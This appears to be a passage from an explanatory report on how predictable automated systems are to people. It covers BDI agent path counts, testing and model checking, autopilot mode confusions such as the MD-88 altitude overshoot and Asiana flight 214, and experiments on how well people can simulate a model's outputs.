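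For plans with subgoals, Winikoff and Cranefield assumed one action before, between and after the subgoals. Suppose each of the two subgoals can succeed in *S* ways and fail in *F* ways. The plan then succeeds in *S*² ways. It can fail at any of its five steps, which gives 1 + *F* + *S* + *SF* + *S*² ways. Starting with a bottom plan that has a single action, the numbers grow like this:

| Part of the tree | Ways to succeed | Ways to fail |
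|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan (one action) | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom goal | 4 | 2 |
| Middle plan | 16 | 31 |
| Middle goal | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top plan | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

In a tree with only 21 goals and 62 actions, retrying plans raises the number of successful paths from 128 to more than six trillion. With three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, the number rises from 1,594,323 to about 10^107. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected deeper and broader trees to allow more behavior, but the size of this effect surprised them.

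The totals include many runs in which an implausible number of actions fail, so a second count covers only runs with few failures. The tree with three plans, three subgoals and three layers still has about 10^48 successful paths in which at most one action in ten fails. Small plan libraries can also produce very large numbers. One example is a goal with two plans, one that performs a single action and another that performs an action and then pursues the same goal again. It has about 4 × 10^13 successful sequences of up to 62 actions.

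Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model against working software by building two small trees in JACK, a commercial platform for BDI agents, and forcing the program through every possible choice and failure. The larger tree produced the same 162 sequences as their model.

### Forecasting the sequence and forecasting success

A few paths might account for nearly all of an agent's runs, so counting paths isn't enough to tell how predictable the agent is. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore also calculated probabilities. In their example, every goal has three plans, every plan above the bottom level has three subgoals, and each action fails 5 percent of the time.

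| Layers of goals | Actions if nothing fails | Goal fails, without retries | Goal fails, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 25 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 79 | 98% | 0.86% |

Without retries, one failed action makes the whole run fail. If each action independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance that 25 actions all work is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent, and for 79 actions it is under 2 percent.

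With retries, a goal fails only if all three of its plans do. At the bottom level, the probability of this is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. A plan one level up has four actions and three of these subgoals, so it fails about 18.6 percent of the time, nearly always because of its own actions. Its goal therefore fails 0.64 percent of the time. At the next level, the subgoals are slightly less reliable, so a plan fails 20.1 percent of the time and its goal fails 0.81 percent of the time. Because retries at each level recover from most subgoal failures, the goal failure rate levels off just under 0.9 percent however deep the tree is.

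These figures also show how well an observer could predict the agent's behavior. Suppose the observer knows which plan the agent will try first for each goal. The observer's best forecast of the action sequence is then the most likely one, in which nothing fails. This forecast is right in 28 percent of runs with three layers, but adding a fourth layer reduces that to 1.7 percent. A forecast that the agent will reach its goal is right more than 99 percent of the time in both cases.

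The written plans still help a great deal in predicting the next action. An observer who sees each success and failure, has the same facts as the agent and knows the order in which it tries its plans can predict the next action every time. Predicting the whole run is harder because the plans don't show which actions will fail. Platforms also differ in how they choose among several plans that apply, so an observer who has read the plans but doesn't know the platform's rule may get even the first step wrong.

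A program can also use the goal-plan tree to explain an action afterwards. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee. If asked why it used its own staff card, the agent can give six reasons, but if asked why it did so instead of borrowing a colleague's, it needs to give only two. Tests with people found no clear benefit from explanations, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

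Designers often want the flexibility that makes long runs hard to predict. *Crossing the agent technology chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) describes a project for the UK Ministry of Defence to simulate soldiers. Earlier simulators followed fixed scripts, which made them predictable but unable to respond to unexpected events. The project used JACK agents that could change tactics when, for example, a soldier was tired, but its users found it hard to trace and understand the whole system's behavior.

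### When retries stop helping

The steady success rate depends on the calculation's assumptions that the trees are uniform, that actions fail independently of one another, and that the agent always has another applicable plan until it has tried them all.

Winikoff and Cranefield relaxed the last assumption by adding some chance, each time the agent looks for a plan, that it finds none whose condition holds. If that chance is 1 percent, goals fail 2.2, 2.6 and 2.8 percent of the time with two, three and four layers. If it is 5 percent, they fail 9.4, 12.8 and 16.5 percent of the time. The agent still fails far less often than it would without retries, but its failure rate now grows noticeably with depth. An author who wants a dependable agent therefore has a reason to include plans that always apply, like the bus plan.

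The reliability of the actions also matters. If actions fail 10 percent of the time and a plan is always available, the same formulas give failure rates of 4.1, 7.5 and 11 percent for two, three and four layers, and 52 percent for eight. For trees with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, the goal's failure rate levels off as the tree gets deeper if actions fail less than about 7.5 percent of the time, but rises toward 100 percent if they fail more often.

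The assumption most likely to be wrong in practice is that plans fail independently, because alternative plans often share a weakness. If a snowstorm stops the trains, the buses and the bicycle on one day in twenty, the agent will fail to get home at least 5 percent of the time, however many such plans its author writes. The formulas would multiply three small probabilities and give a much lower figure. To forecast success, an observer needs to know what could make several plans fail together, and the goal-plan tree doesn't contain that information.

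A high success rate also does not show how the agent reaches its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves a goal by turning every light at a junction green, which counts as a success even though the behavior is wrong. In another example, the controller correctly stops trying to route cars across a key bridge because an accident has blocked it, but this counts as a failure. When an agent has trillions of ways to succeed, an observer can be almost certain that it will reach its goal without knowing whether it will do something unacceptable on the way.

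### Managing changes to cars at Daimler

Real goal-plan trees are less regular than these. *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) describes a prototype that the carmaker Daimler built to manage changes to its products. When an engineer proposes a change, many departments must assess its cost, technical feasibility and regulatory compliance before anyone decides whether to make it. The standard process was too slow for minor changes, and more than a quarter of all changes already went through a shortened version. Daimler wanted a process that could adapt to each case.

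The main goal was to manage the change and get it into the car. The designers divided this into five subgoals: to initiate the request, describe it, evaluate it, decide on it and implement the change. They divided these further and wrote plans for the smallest ones. Each plan had a condition that referred to facts about the case, such as its urgency and the car line it affected. For the subgoal of naming the person responsible for the request, for example, the right plan depended partly on whether the person who started the request had already taken that role.

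Winikoff and Cranefield counted 57 goals in the published diagram of the tree. Without retries it allows 294,912 successful paths. With retries, the number depends on how many actions each plan contains:

| Actions per plan | Successful paths with retries |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^12 |
| 2 | about 6 × 10^15 |
| 4 | about 3 × 10^20 |

These estimates are low because the actual plans were more complicated than a fixed list of actions. The tree also has plans only at the bottom, which leaves the agent fewer choices than a typical BDI tree of that size. Winikoff and Cranefield counted what the structure allows because they did not have access to the running system.

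The developers had trouble long before they reached such numbers. A single process model had to cover all ten scenarios they tested. One of the big challenges, in a passage that Winikoff and Cranefield quote, was to "keep the model consistent and to define the right context conditions" for every scenario. Many conditions could refer to the same fact, so changing that fact could start some plans, skip other goals and alter a large part of the process. Some plans could also switch goals off and on again, and the goal tree did not show these connections. The developers had written every condition themselves, in a notation meant for business users, and still asked for better tools to analyze how the conditions depended on one another.

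### How many tests are enough

Software developers usually check that a program works by testing it, and one strict standard is to test every path through the program at least once. The tree with 62 actions has about 25 trillion paths, counting both successes and failures, so testing them all would take nearly 800 years at a thousand tests per second. The failed paths are especially hard to cover because they outnumber the successful ones and the agent rarely takes them.

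Ordinary programs can have many paths too, so Winikoff and Cranefield compared BDI agents with ordinary programs of the same size. These programs consisted of single statements, sequences and choices, with no loops. Such a program with *m* statements has at most about 3^(*m*/3) paths, which it reaches when it is a long series of three-way choices. With 62 statements, the maximum is just under 7 billion, about 900 times fewer than the successful paths of the BDI agent with 62 actions. Few programs come near the maximum. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is between four and five.

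Hardly anyone tests every path, even in ordinary software. A more common minimum is to test every *branch*, which means taking each option at each decision point at least once. Suppose an agent has to buy dinner with cash or a card, then travel home by bus or train. There are four paths if nothing fails, but two tests cover every branch, one with cash and the train and the other with a card and the bus.

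Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, calculated how many tests the branch standard requires for the trees in the earlier study. The answer was between 78 and 4,767, which a development team can manage. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, raised these figures and compared them with ordinary programs that have a realistic share of exception handlers, the parts of a program that take over when something goes wrong:

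| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, layers | Successful paths with retries | Tests to cover every branch | Most tests that an ordinary program of equal size needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | about 6 × 10^12 | 141 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | about 10^107 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | about 2 × 10^157 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | about 3 × 10^184 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The agents need more branch tests than the ordinary programs in three of the four cases, but the gap is far smaller than it was for paths. Removing retries eliminates nearly all the paths but barely changes the number of branch tests, because retries mostly create new combinations of the same choices, and the branch standard doesn't require testing those combinations.

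Whether this is good enough depends on how much an agent's past affects its later actions. If the bus takes only cash and the agent has just spent its last cash on dinner, the bus plan fails. The two tests above never try that combination. The go-home plans have a similar weakness. The agent can choose to cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, but this condition holds even when the agent is at the bus stop and the bicycle is still at the office, where the plan can't work. Winikoff and Cranefield chose the stricter standard because an agent keeps changing its surroundings and a plan may behave differently after another has failed halfway. Winikoff's later papers also treat branch coverage as a minimum. A few thousand tests can show that each written choice works in at least one situation, but they leave most of the sequences untried.

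Developers could make an agent easier to test by writing fewer plans or turning off retries, but they would lose the reliability that made its outcomes easy to forecast. Winikoff and Cranefield compare the remaining uncertainty to the uncertainty about a pilot or surgeon, whom people can train and examine but whose behavior they can't guarantee in every situation. Where mistakes are dangerous, they recommend safeguards around the agent, such as a backup system or a second check on its information.

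### Checking every decision without listing every run

Another way to get assurance is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and reports any that break a given rule. It can cover an enormous number of sequences because many of them lead to the same state. For example, a robot can search nine squares in 362,880 different orders. But what it can do next depends only on which squares it has finished and which one it is in, and there are about 2,300 such combinations.

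In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) model-checked the decision-making part of BDI agents. Because a complete model of an agent's surroundings is hard to build and full of hidden assumptions, they left the surroundings out and had the checker supply the agent with every combination of inputs from a stated list, regardless of their cause. The checker ran the agent's actual code, so there was no separate model of the agent that might differ from the program.

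In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They proved that whenever the robot's memory contains the belief that it can leave, it also contains the belief that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that a robot that never detects anyone eventually records a visit to every square. To prove that the robot will actually find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving and never be in the same square as the robot.

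They also checked agents that steer satellites into formation in low Earth orbit, where ground stations can contact a satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. The team had already tested the software on physical models in a laboratory and in simulation, where a program they called a "gremlin" caused equipment failures. The model checker still found gaps in the plans because it went through every sequence of events, including unusual ones nobody had thought to test. In one case, the agent had already abandoned a maneuver when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired broke again. The team added plans for these cases.

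For a car with adaptive cruise control, the team proved that the agent accelerates only when its stored beliefs include being at a safe distance from the car in front. They proved a similar rule for changing lanes. The checker included inputs in which the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time, which could happen if a sensor were faulty. Earlier researchers had proved that cars do not collide if they follow a particular distance rule. The team showed that the agent follows that rule while pursuing its other goals, such as reaching the speed limit or overtaking.

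Each of these results is a case of bounded competence. It covers every run that the listed inputs allow, including runs that no author imagined. It also separates good routes from bad ones, which a success rate cannot do. A designer could use the same method to check that a traffic agent never turns all the lights green.

But the method was slow. Checking the satellite agent took 10 seconds when nothing could break, with 33 states to explore. When any of the three thrusters could break, there were 16,609 states and the check took an hour and 19 minutes. With a stronger property and extra assumptions about repairs, the problem was too large to check for all three thrusters, so the team allowed only one to fail. Each additional sensor multiplies the combinations of inputs. In 2016, Winikoff judged in the full workshop version of *How Testable are BDI Agents?* that these methods were not yet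 ready for realistic programs.

The proofs also concern the agent's memory, which may not match the world. The cruise-control agent accelerates only when its memory contains the entry "safe", but a faulty distance sensor could add that entry when the car in front is a few meters away. To predict the car's behavior on the road from the agent's decisions, engineers need separate evidence that the sensors, the safe-distance calculation and the brakes work.

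## Autopilot modes that follow written rules and still surprise pilots

The proofs about the cruise-control car concerned the agent's own memory. In an airliner the pilots' memory matters too, because they keep track of what the autopilot is doing and act on what they believe. Autopilots change their behavior by fixed, written rules, and six rules roughly describe how one levels off an aircraft. Experienced crews have still seen an aircraft climb past the altitude they had set, or slow down while they thought the automation was controlling its speed.

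### What a flight mode is

A *flight mode* determines what the autopilot controls and which target it aims for. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has dialed in, such as 2,000 feet a minute. In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps its speed at the dialed value. In altitude hold, it stays level. The *autothrottle*, which adjusts engine thrust, has its own modes. Pilots select modes on a control panel and read the active ones on a small display called the flight mode annunciator.

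Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that the automation also switches modes without a command from the pilot, both when the aircraft reaches a target and to keep it within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, if a climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to another mode. The rate of climb may then change dramatically although nobody has touched the controls. All these switches are deterministic, so a program with the rules and the current settings could predict every one.

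Pilots can even miss a mode change they caused themselves. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reprinted a DC-9 captain's report that the first officer, while cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe, knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. In light turbulence, the crew did not notice until an alert sounded when the plane was 250 feet too high.

### The climb through 5,000 feet

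In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and researchers observed five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA described one of these cases in 1995, and Rushby, Crow and Palmer retold it in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (1999).

The crew had leveled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the *altitude capture*. Once armed, this function waits until the aircraft nears the set altitude, then levels it off. The captain chose vertical speed mode for the climb and switched to airspeed mode while passing 4,000 feet. The capture stayed armed, so the aircraft was still due to level off at 5,000.

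Three seconds later, the aircraft came close enough to the set altitude to trigger the capture. The autopilot switched to a leveling-off mode, which guides the aircraft smoothly to that altitude, and turned the capture off. A tenth of a second later, the captain moved the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which replaced the leveling-off mode with vertical speed mode. Vertical speed mode has no upper limit of its own, and the capture that would have limited the climb was now off. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at full climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

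The captain's explanation was also wrong. The capture had armed, and it was no longer armed because it had triggered. Half a second earlier, the same turn of the wheel would have changed only the climb rate. The only sign of the difference was that the annunciator's window for armed modes had changed from "ALT" to blank. At 4,000 feet a minute, the crew had less than 15 seconds to notice before the aircraft passed its target altitude.

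### Running a pilot's beliefs beside the autopilot's rules

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wanted to know whether a program could find such surprises in a design. His paper *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) describes a method that explores every reachable state, like the checks on BDI agents, but follows two systems side by side, the autopilot and a pilot's beliefs about it.

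Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the climb mode and whether the capture is armed. Six events can change them:

| Event | Climb mode | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No change |
| Pilot selects airspeed | Airspeed | No change |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Altitude hold | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | No change | Armed if it was off, off if it was armed |
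| Aircraft comes near the set altitude | Leveling-off, if the capture is armed | Off |
| Aircraft reaches the set altitude | Altitude hold, if leveling off or if the capture is armed | Off |

Rushby models the pilot's belief with only one variable, whether the climb has a limit. Pressing the capture button turns the limit on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. Coming near the altitude does not affect the limit in this model, because a pilot may reasonably treat the leveling-off mode as a detail of how the autopilot works. Rushby wanted only a plausible belief, of the kind that training materials suggest, rather than a reproduction of any real pilot's thinking.

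The two systems agree as long as the pilot believes in a limit exactly when the capture is armed or the aircraft is leveling off. With four climb modes, two capture settings and two possible beliefs, there are at most 16 combinations. The program tried the events in different orders and found a disagreement after three steps:

| Event | Climb mode | Capture | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No limit |
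| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Armed | Limit |
| Aircraft comes near the set altitude | Leveling-off | Off | Limit |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | Limit |

The last row is the captain's situation at about 4,100 feet. The search took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Palmer had already found the same flaw by analyzing the rules by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. When Rushby put this repair into the model, the program found that selecting altitude hold on the way up now turned the capture off, although the pilot would expect it to stay armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, though they had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals.

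Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspends the capture, but the program found another surprise. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during leveling-off would believe the limit was gone, while the aircraft went on leveling off. Finally, Rushby made the button do nothing in that mode. The final model has seven reachable states, and the program tried all 41 possible steps from them and found no disagreement.

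That agreement still depends on the pilot knowing that the button does nothing during leveling-off, because in the final model a press that has no effect also leaves the pilot's belief unchanged. Rushby chose this solution for simplicity and wrote that the best one was not obvious.

Rushby then modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment, and the program found many disagreements. Rushby added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action. After that, no pilot action ended in a disagreement, even if the pilot's memory had failed beforehand.

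Rushby did not know whether these rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he began with a surprise that Palmer had already documented. The method is better supported by its discovery of a flaw in the repair that a careful hand analysis had not reported. The model was tiny, but Rushby noted that such programs routinely explore tens of millions of states in other fields.

In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to a specification for a system with a driver. They found 23 transitions for which the text did not specify a single result, and traced them to three ambiguities. Two manufacturers could follow that specification faithfully and build systems that behave differently. Byrnes and Sturton also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules against leaving the driver unsure of the system's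 internal state.

### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 operating as Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the sequence of events. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft toward the altitude set on the control panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

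The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. At 500 feet the speed had just dropped to the correct 137 knots, but with the engines at idle it kept falling to 103 knots. The crew began to abort the landing below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

William Bramble, one of the investigators, told a Flight Safety Foundation meeting that the pilot expected the autothrottle to resume control of the speed, and to "wake up" and add power if the speed became unsafe. The 777 has a wake-up feature, but it does not work in HOLD. The display showed the change to HOLD for 10 seconds, and none of the three pilots noticed. Bramble said the crew's beliefs also affected where they looked, since they had less reason to check a speed they thought the automation was controlling.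 The instructor in the other seat took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24.

Under another rule, the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed if the autopilot is disconnected and both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, are switched off. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and then turning one back on. The instructor loosely followed it, but the two were never off at the same time. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have kept the speed at 137 knots if they had been. The 777's operating and training manuals did not mention this rule, according to NTSB slides.

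The NTSB listed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach first among the causes. It also found that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had "inadequately described", contributed to the accident. According to FlightGlobal's report on the board's hearing, a ground instructor who had taught the accident pilot had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed three times and "still didn't understand it". A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot who flew the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, didn't understand the feature either. The instructor called the behavior an "anomaly", but board member Robert Sumwalt objected that the aircraft was designed to work that way.

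The 777's autothrottle had fixed rules that its designers could state, but the people who depended on those rules could not read them in full, because they had only the manuals, which were incomplete. Even with unlimited time, the crew could not have worked out the effect of the two flight-director switches from those manuals.

### How often pilots are surprised

Sarter, Woods and Billings used the term *automation surprise* in 1997 for cases where automation does something its crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. One common cause is *mode confusion*, in which the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes.

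Sarter and Woods had earlier sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who answered, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent that it had modes and features they did not understand. These shares may be too high for the whole group, because pilots who had experienced problems had more reason to reply. The pilots also described 28 cases of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Another 54 reports concerned data entries that were rejected because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software, so a pilot could know one version's rules well while flying with another.

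*Automation surprise*, a later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by de Boer and Hurts, reported about three surprises per pilot per year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one flight in a hundred, and pilots usually predict the automation well enough. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which analyzed the same survey, reported that 90 percent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and that one resulted in damage.

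However, the survey could count only the surprises that pilots noticed. In 89 percent of the cases, the pilot who answered had discovered the problem personally. A simulator study suggests that many mode errors may go undetected. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches in a mode that keeps the aircraft on a chosen descent angle. During one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well below its intended path.

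Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested whether pilots could explain surprises on paper. They gave airline pilots short descriptions of properly working automation that did something unexpected, and asked what had caused it. In the altitude case, a pilot sets a new, lower altitude just as the autopilot starts to level off, and the aircraft keeps climbing. The autopilot has already entered its capture mode and does not respond to the new setting. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable:

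| What surprised the crew | Pilots who could explain it |
|---|---|
| The aircraft overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway | 83% |
| The aircraft ignored the new altitude and kept climbing | 49% |
| The aircraft did not turn when told to, just after takeoff | 48% |
| The aircraft did not follow a change of runway | 29% |
| The aircraft missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

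Pilots did best on the overshoot, which can also happen to someone flying by hand. They did worst when the answer depended on calculations and stored data inside the flight computer. Pilots answering a questionnaire know that something odd has happened and have more time to think than they would in a cockpit, but they have no displays to consult, and some scenarios may not have applied to their own aircraft.

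The same pilots rated hydraulics the most predictable of the aircraft's systems and the flight management system the least, apart from the human crew. Captains rated the flight management system slightly more predictable than first officers did, but rank made no difference to how well pilots explained the surprises.

### Training or design

One could argue that better training in the rules would prevent these surprises. Flight 214 partly supports this. The NTSB concluded that the pilot's "faulty mental model" led him to switch off the speed control by accident, and the ground instructor said he had warned a group of students, including this pilot, about the exceptions to the wake-up feature. Mauro and colleagues also favor better training. They argue that designers cannot make the automation much simpler, because it has to fly in complicated conditions. They want pilots to learn what each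 mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what happens when it reaches or misses that target.

But their own results suggest that more of the existing training may not be enough. Neither flying hours, nor experience with automation, nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who could explain the surprises. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of government and industry, found that training had not completely eliminated such errors. Asiana blamed the 777's design, and KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle before the crash. The NTSB recommended both simpler automation and better training.

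The two cases also differ in what the pilot was missing. On flight 214, the pilot didn't know a rule. The display showed "HOLD", and a pilot who saw it and knew what it implied could have predicted that the speed would keep falling. Training can teach a rule if somebody has written it down.

The MD-88 captain could have known all six rules and still made the same mistake, because the mode had changed a tenth of a second before he moved the wheel. He could not easily have predicted that moment. Mauro and colleagues point out that the altitude at which an autopilot begins to capture varies with the aircraft's speed and climb, and that crews cannot set it. Training him to reread the annunciator after every change might have helped him catch the error before 5,000 feet, but preventing it would have required changing the autopilot's rules, for example by keeping the capture armed until the aircraft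 is level.

Rushby suggested judging such designs before anyone flies them by looking for the simplest set of beliefs a pilot needs to track the machine. In the simplified version by Rushby and colleagues, the pilot's mental model has three states: holding altitude, climbing with a limit and climbing without one. The autopilot has four, because it has two ways of climbing with a limit, only one of which continues when the pilot turns the wheel. A pilot can learn a fourth state. But if the simplest adequate model has dozens of states, or requires the pilot to remember a long list of earlier settings in order, Rushby would consider the system too complex for people to operate reliably, however clearly its rules are written.

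## Experiments in which people predict a model or an agent

Some pilots misjudged an autopilot because nobody had given them its full rules. Experimenters can remove that obstacle by showing people a complete rule next to a case. They can then ask people to predict the output and compare the answers with those of people who see only inputs and outputs. Most of these experiments use models that produce one output per case, such as a price, and a few use agents that act repeatedly. In the best-known experiment, seeing the rule improved people's predictions when the rule was short and worsened them when it was longer.

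### Simulatability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls the strictest form of transparency *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. This is close to the pencil-and-paper test for a readable specification.

Lipton noticed that a large model can need little work to make one decision. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions but uses only ten for each decision. A person can predict what the tree will do with one loan application by following those ten questions, but may have to read the whole tree to learn whether it ever rejects a certain kind of applicant. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, because a long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural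 network.

Researchers now often use "simulatability" as the name of a measurement. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which explanations help a "simulator", a person or a program, predict a model's outputs. This is action predictability, one of the four properties.

### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They preregistered the experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a model. In its shorter version, the model was a formula with two inputs:

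price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet comes out at $1,015,000, and participants saw that figure rounded to $1.0 million.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some were given the two-input formula, and others were given a version with six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In each group, half saw the coefficients and half saw only the inputs and the predicted price. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose ten ordinary test apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed between the groups with a model.

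After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one, saw its prediction, and then made their own estimate of the sale price. The table gives the average results for the ordinary apartments.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's output | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
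| Two inputs, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People predicted the model's output most accurately when it used two inputs and they could see its formula. But those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none, probably because there were too many numbers to take in. Even the best group was off by about 11 percent of the model's average prediction, although anyone with a calculator could have got every answer right to within rounding. Many participants must have estimated instead of calculating.

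Predicting the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers expected people to follow the short visible formula more closely than the long hidden one, but found no significant difference. Following the model would have helped, since its average error on these apartments was about $180,000.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a large error. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overprices small apartments that have several. One of the two was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the short formula overpriced by $541,000. People with no model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, which the screen showed as $1.5 million.

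The four groups' average estimates for the invented apartment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price. Many people who couldn't see them had wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. They predicted the model's output less accurately but were better at noticing that something was wrong with the price.

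Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, closer to typical American ones, and got the same results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before seeing the model. This time, showing the coefficients did not make the model's errors harder to catch. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment in the earlier experiments, and that having just guessed the model's high price had pulled their own estimates upward.

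The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't, but only when there was no warning. This fits the idea that the coefficients distracted people, although the warning depended on someone already knowing which apartments were unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect such cases.

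### Longer rules and what-if questions

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied length and wording in finer steps than the apartment experiments, which compared a short formula with one four times as long. Participants read sets of if-then rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. In the experiments on length, each set had 2, 5 or 10 lines. The rules stayed on the screen while participants answered questions. Some questions were about what the system would recommend, and others were about whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed.

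Longer rule sets mainly slow people down, by about one second per extra line. Lage and colleagues found that no kind of complexity they tested significantly lowered accuracy, perhaps because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. If the one-second rate held far beyond ten lines, which nobody has checked, a person would need about an hour and a half to work out one decision from 5,000 rules.

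New concepts slowed people down more than length did, by up to about 20 seconds. A rule set can define a named concept once and use the name in later rules, or spell the concept out each time. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the names, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to help. Method libraries in hierarchical planning depend on such names, so someone who traces a plan through several levels of methods is probably slowed in a similar way at each level.

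What-if questions were harder to get right than direct predictions. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were at most a quarter as high. This matters to anyone who reads a rule to learn how an agent would behave in a situation that has not yet come up.

These results come from people who were already fairly good with logical rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. The average person would presumably do worse.

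### Guessing a learned agent's next move

When an agent's policy is a neural network, there is no short rule to show people, so researchers show them explanations of its decisions instead. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a game-playing agent's actions. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never studied computer science or AI. Most of them had played strategy games.

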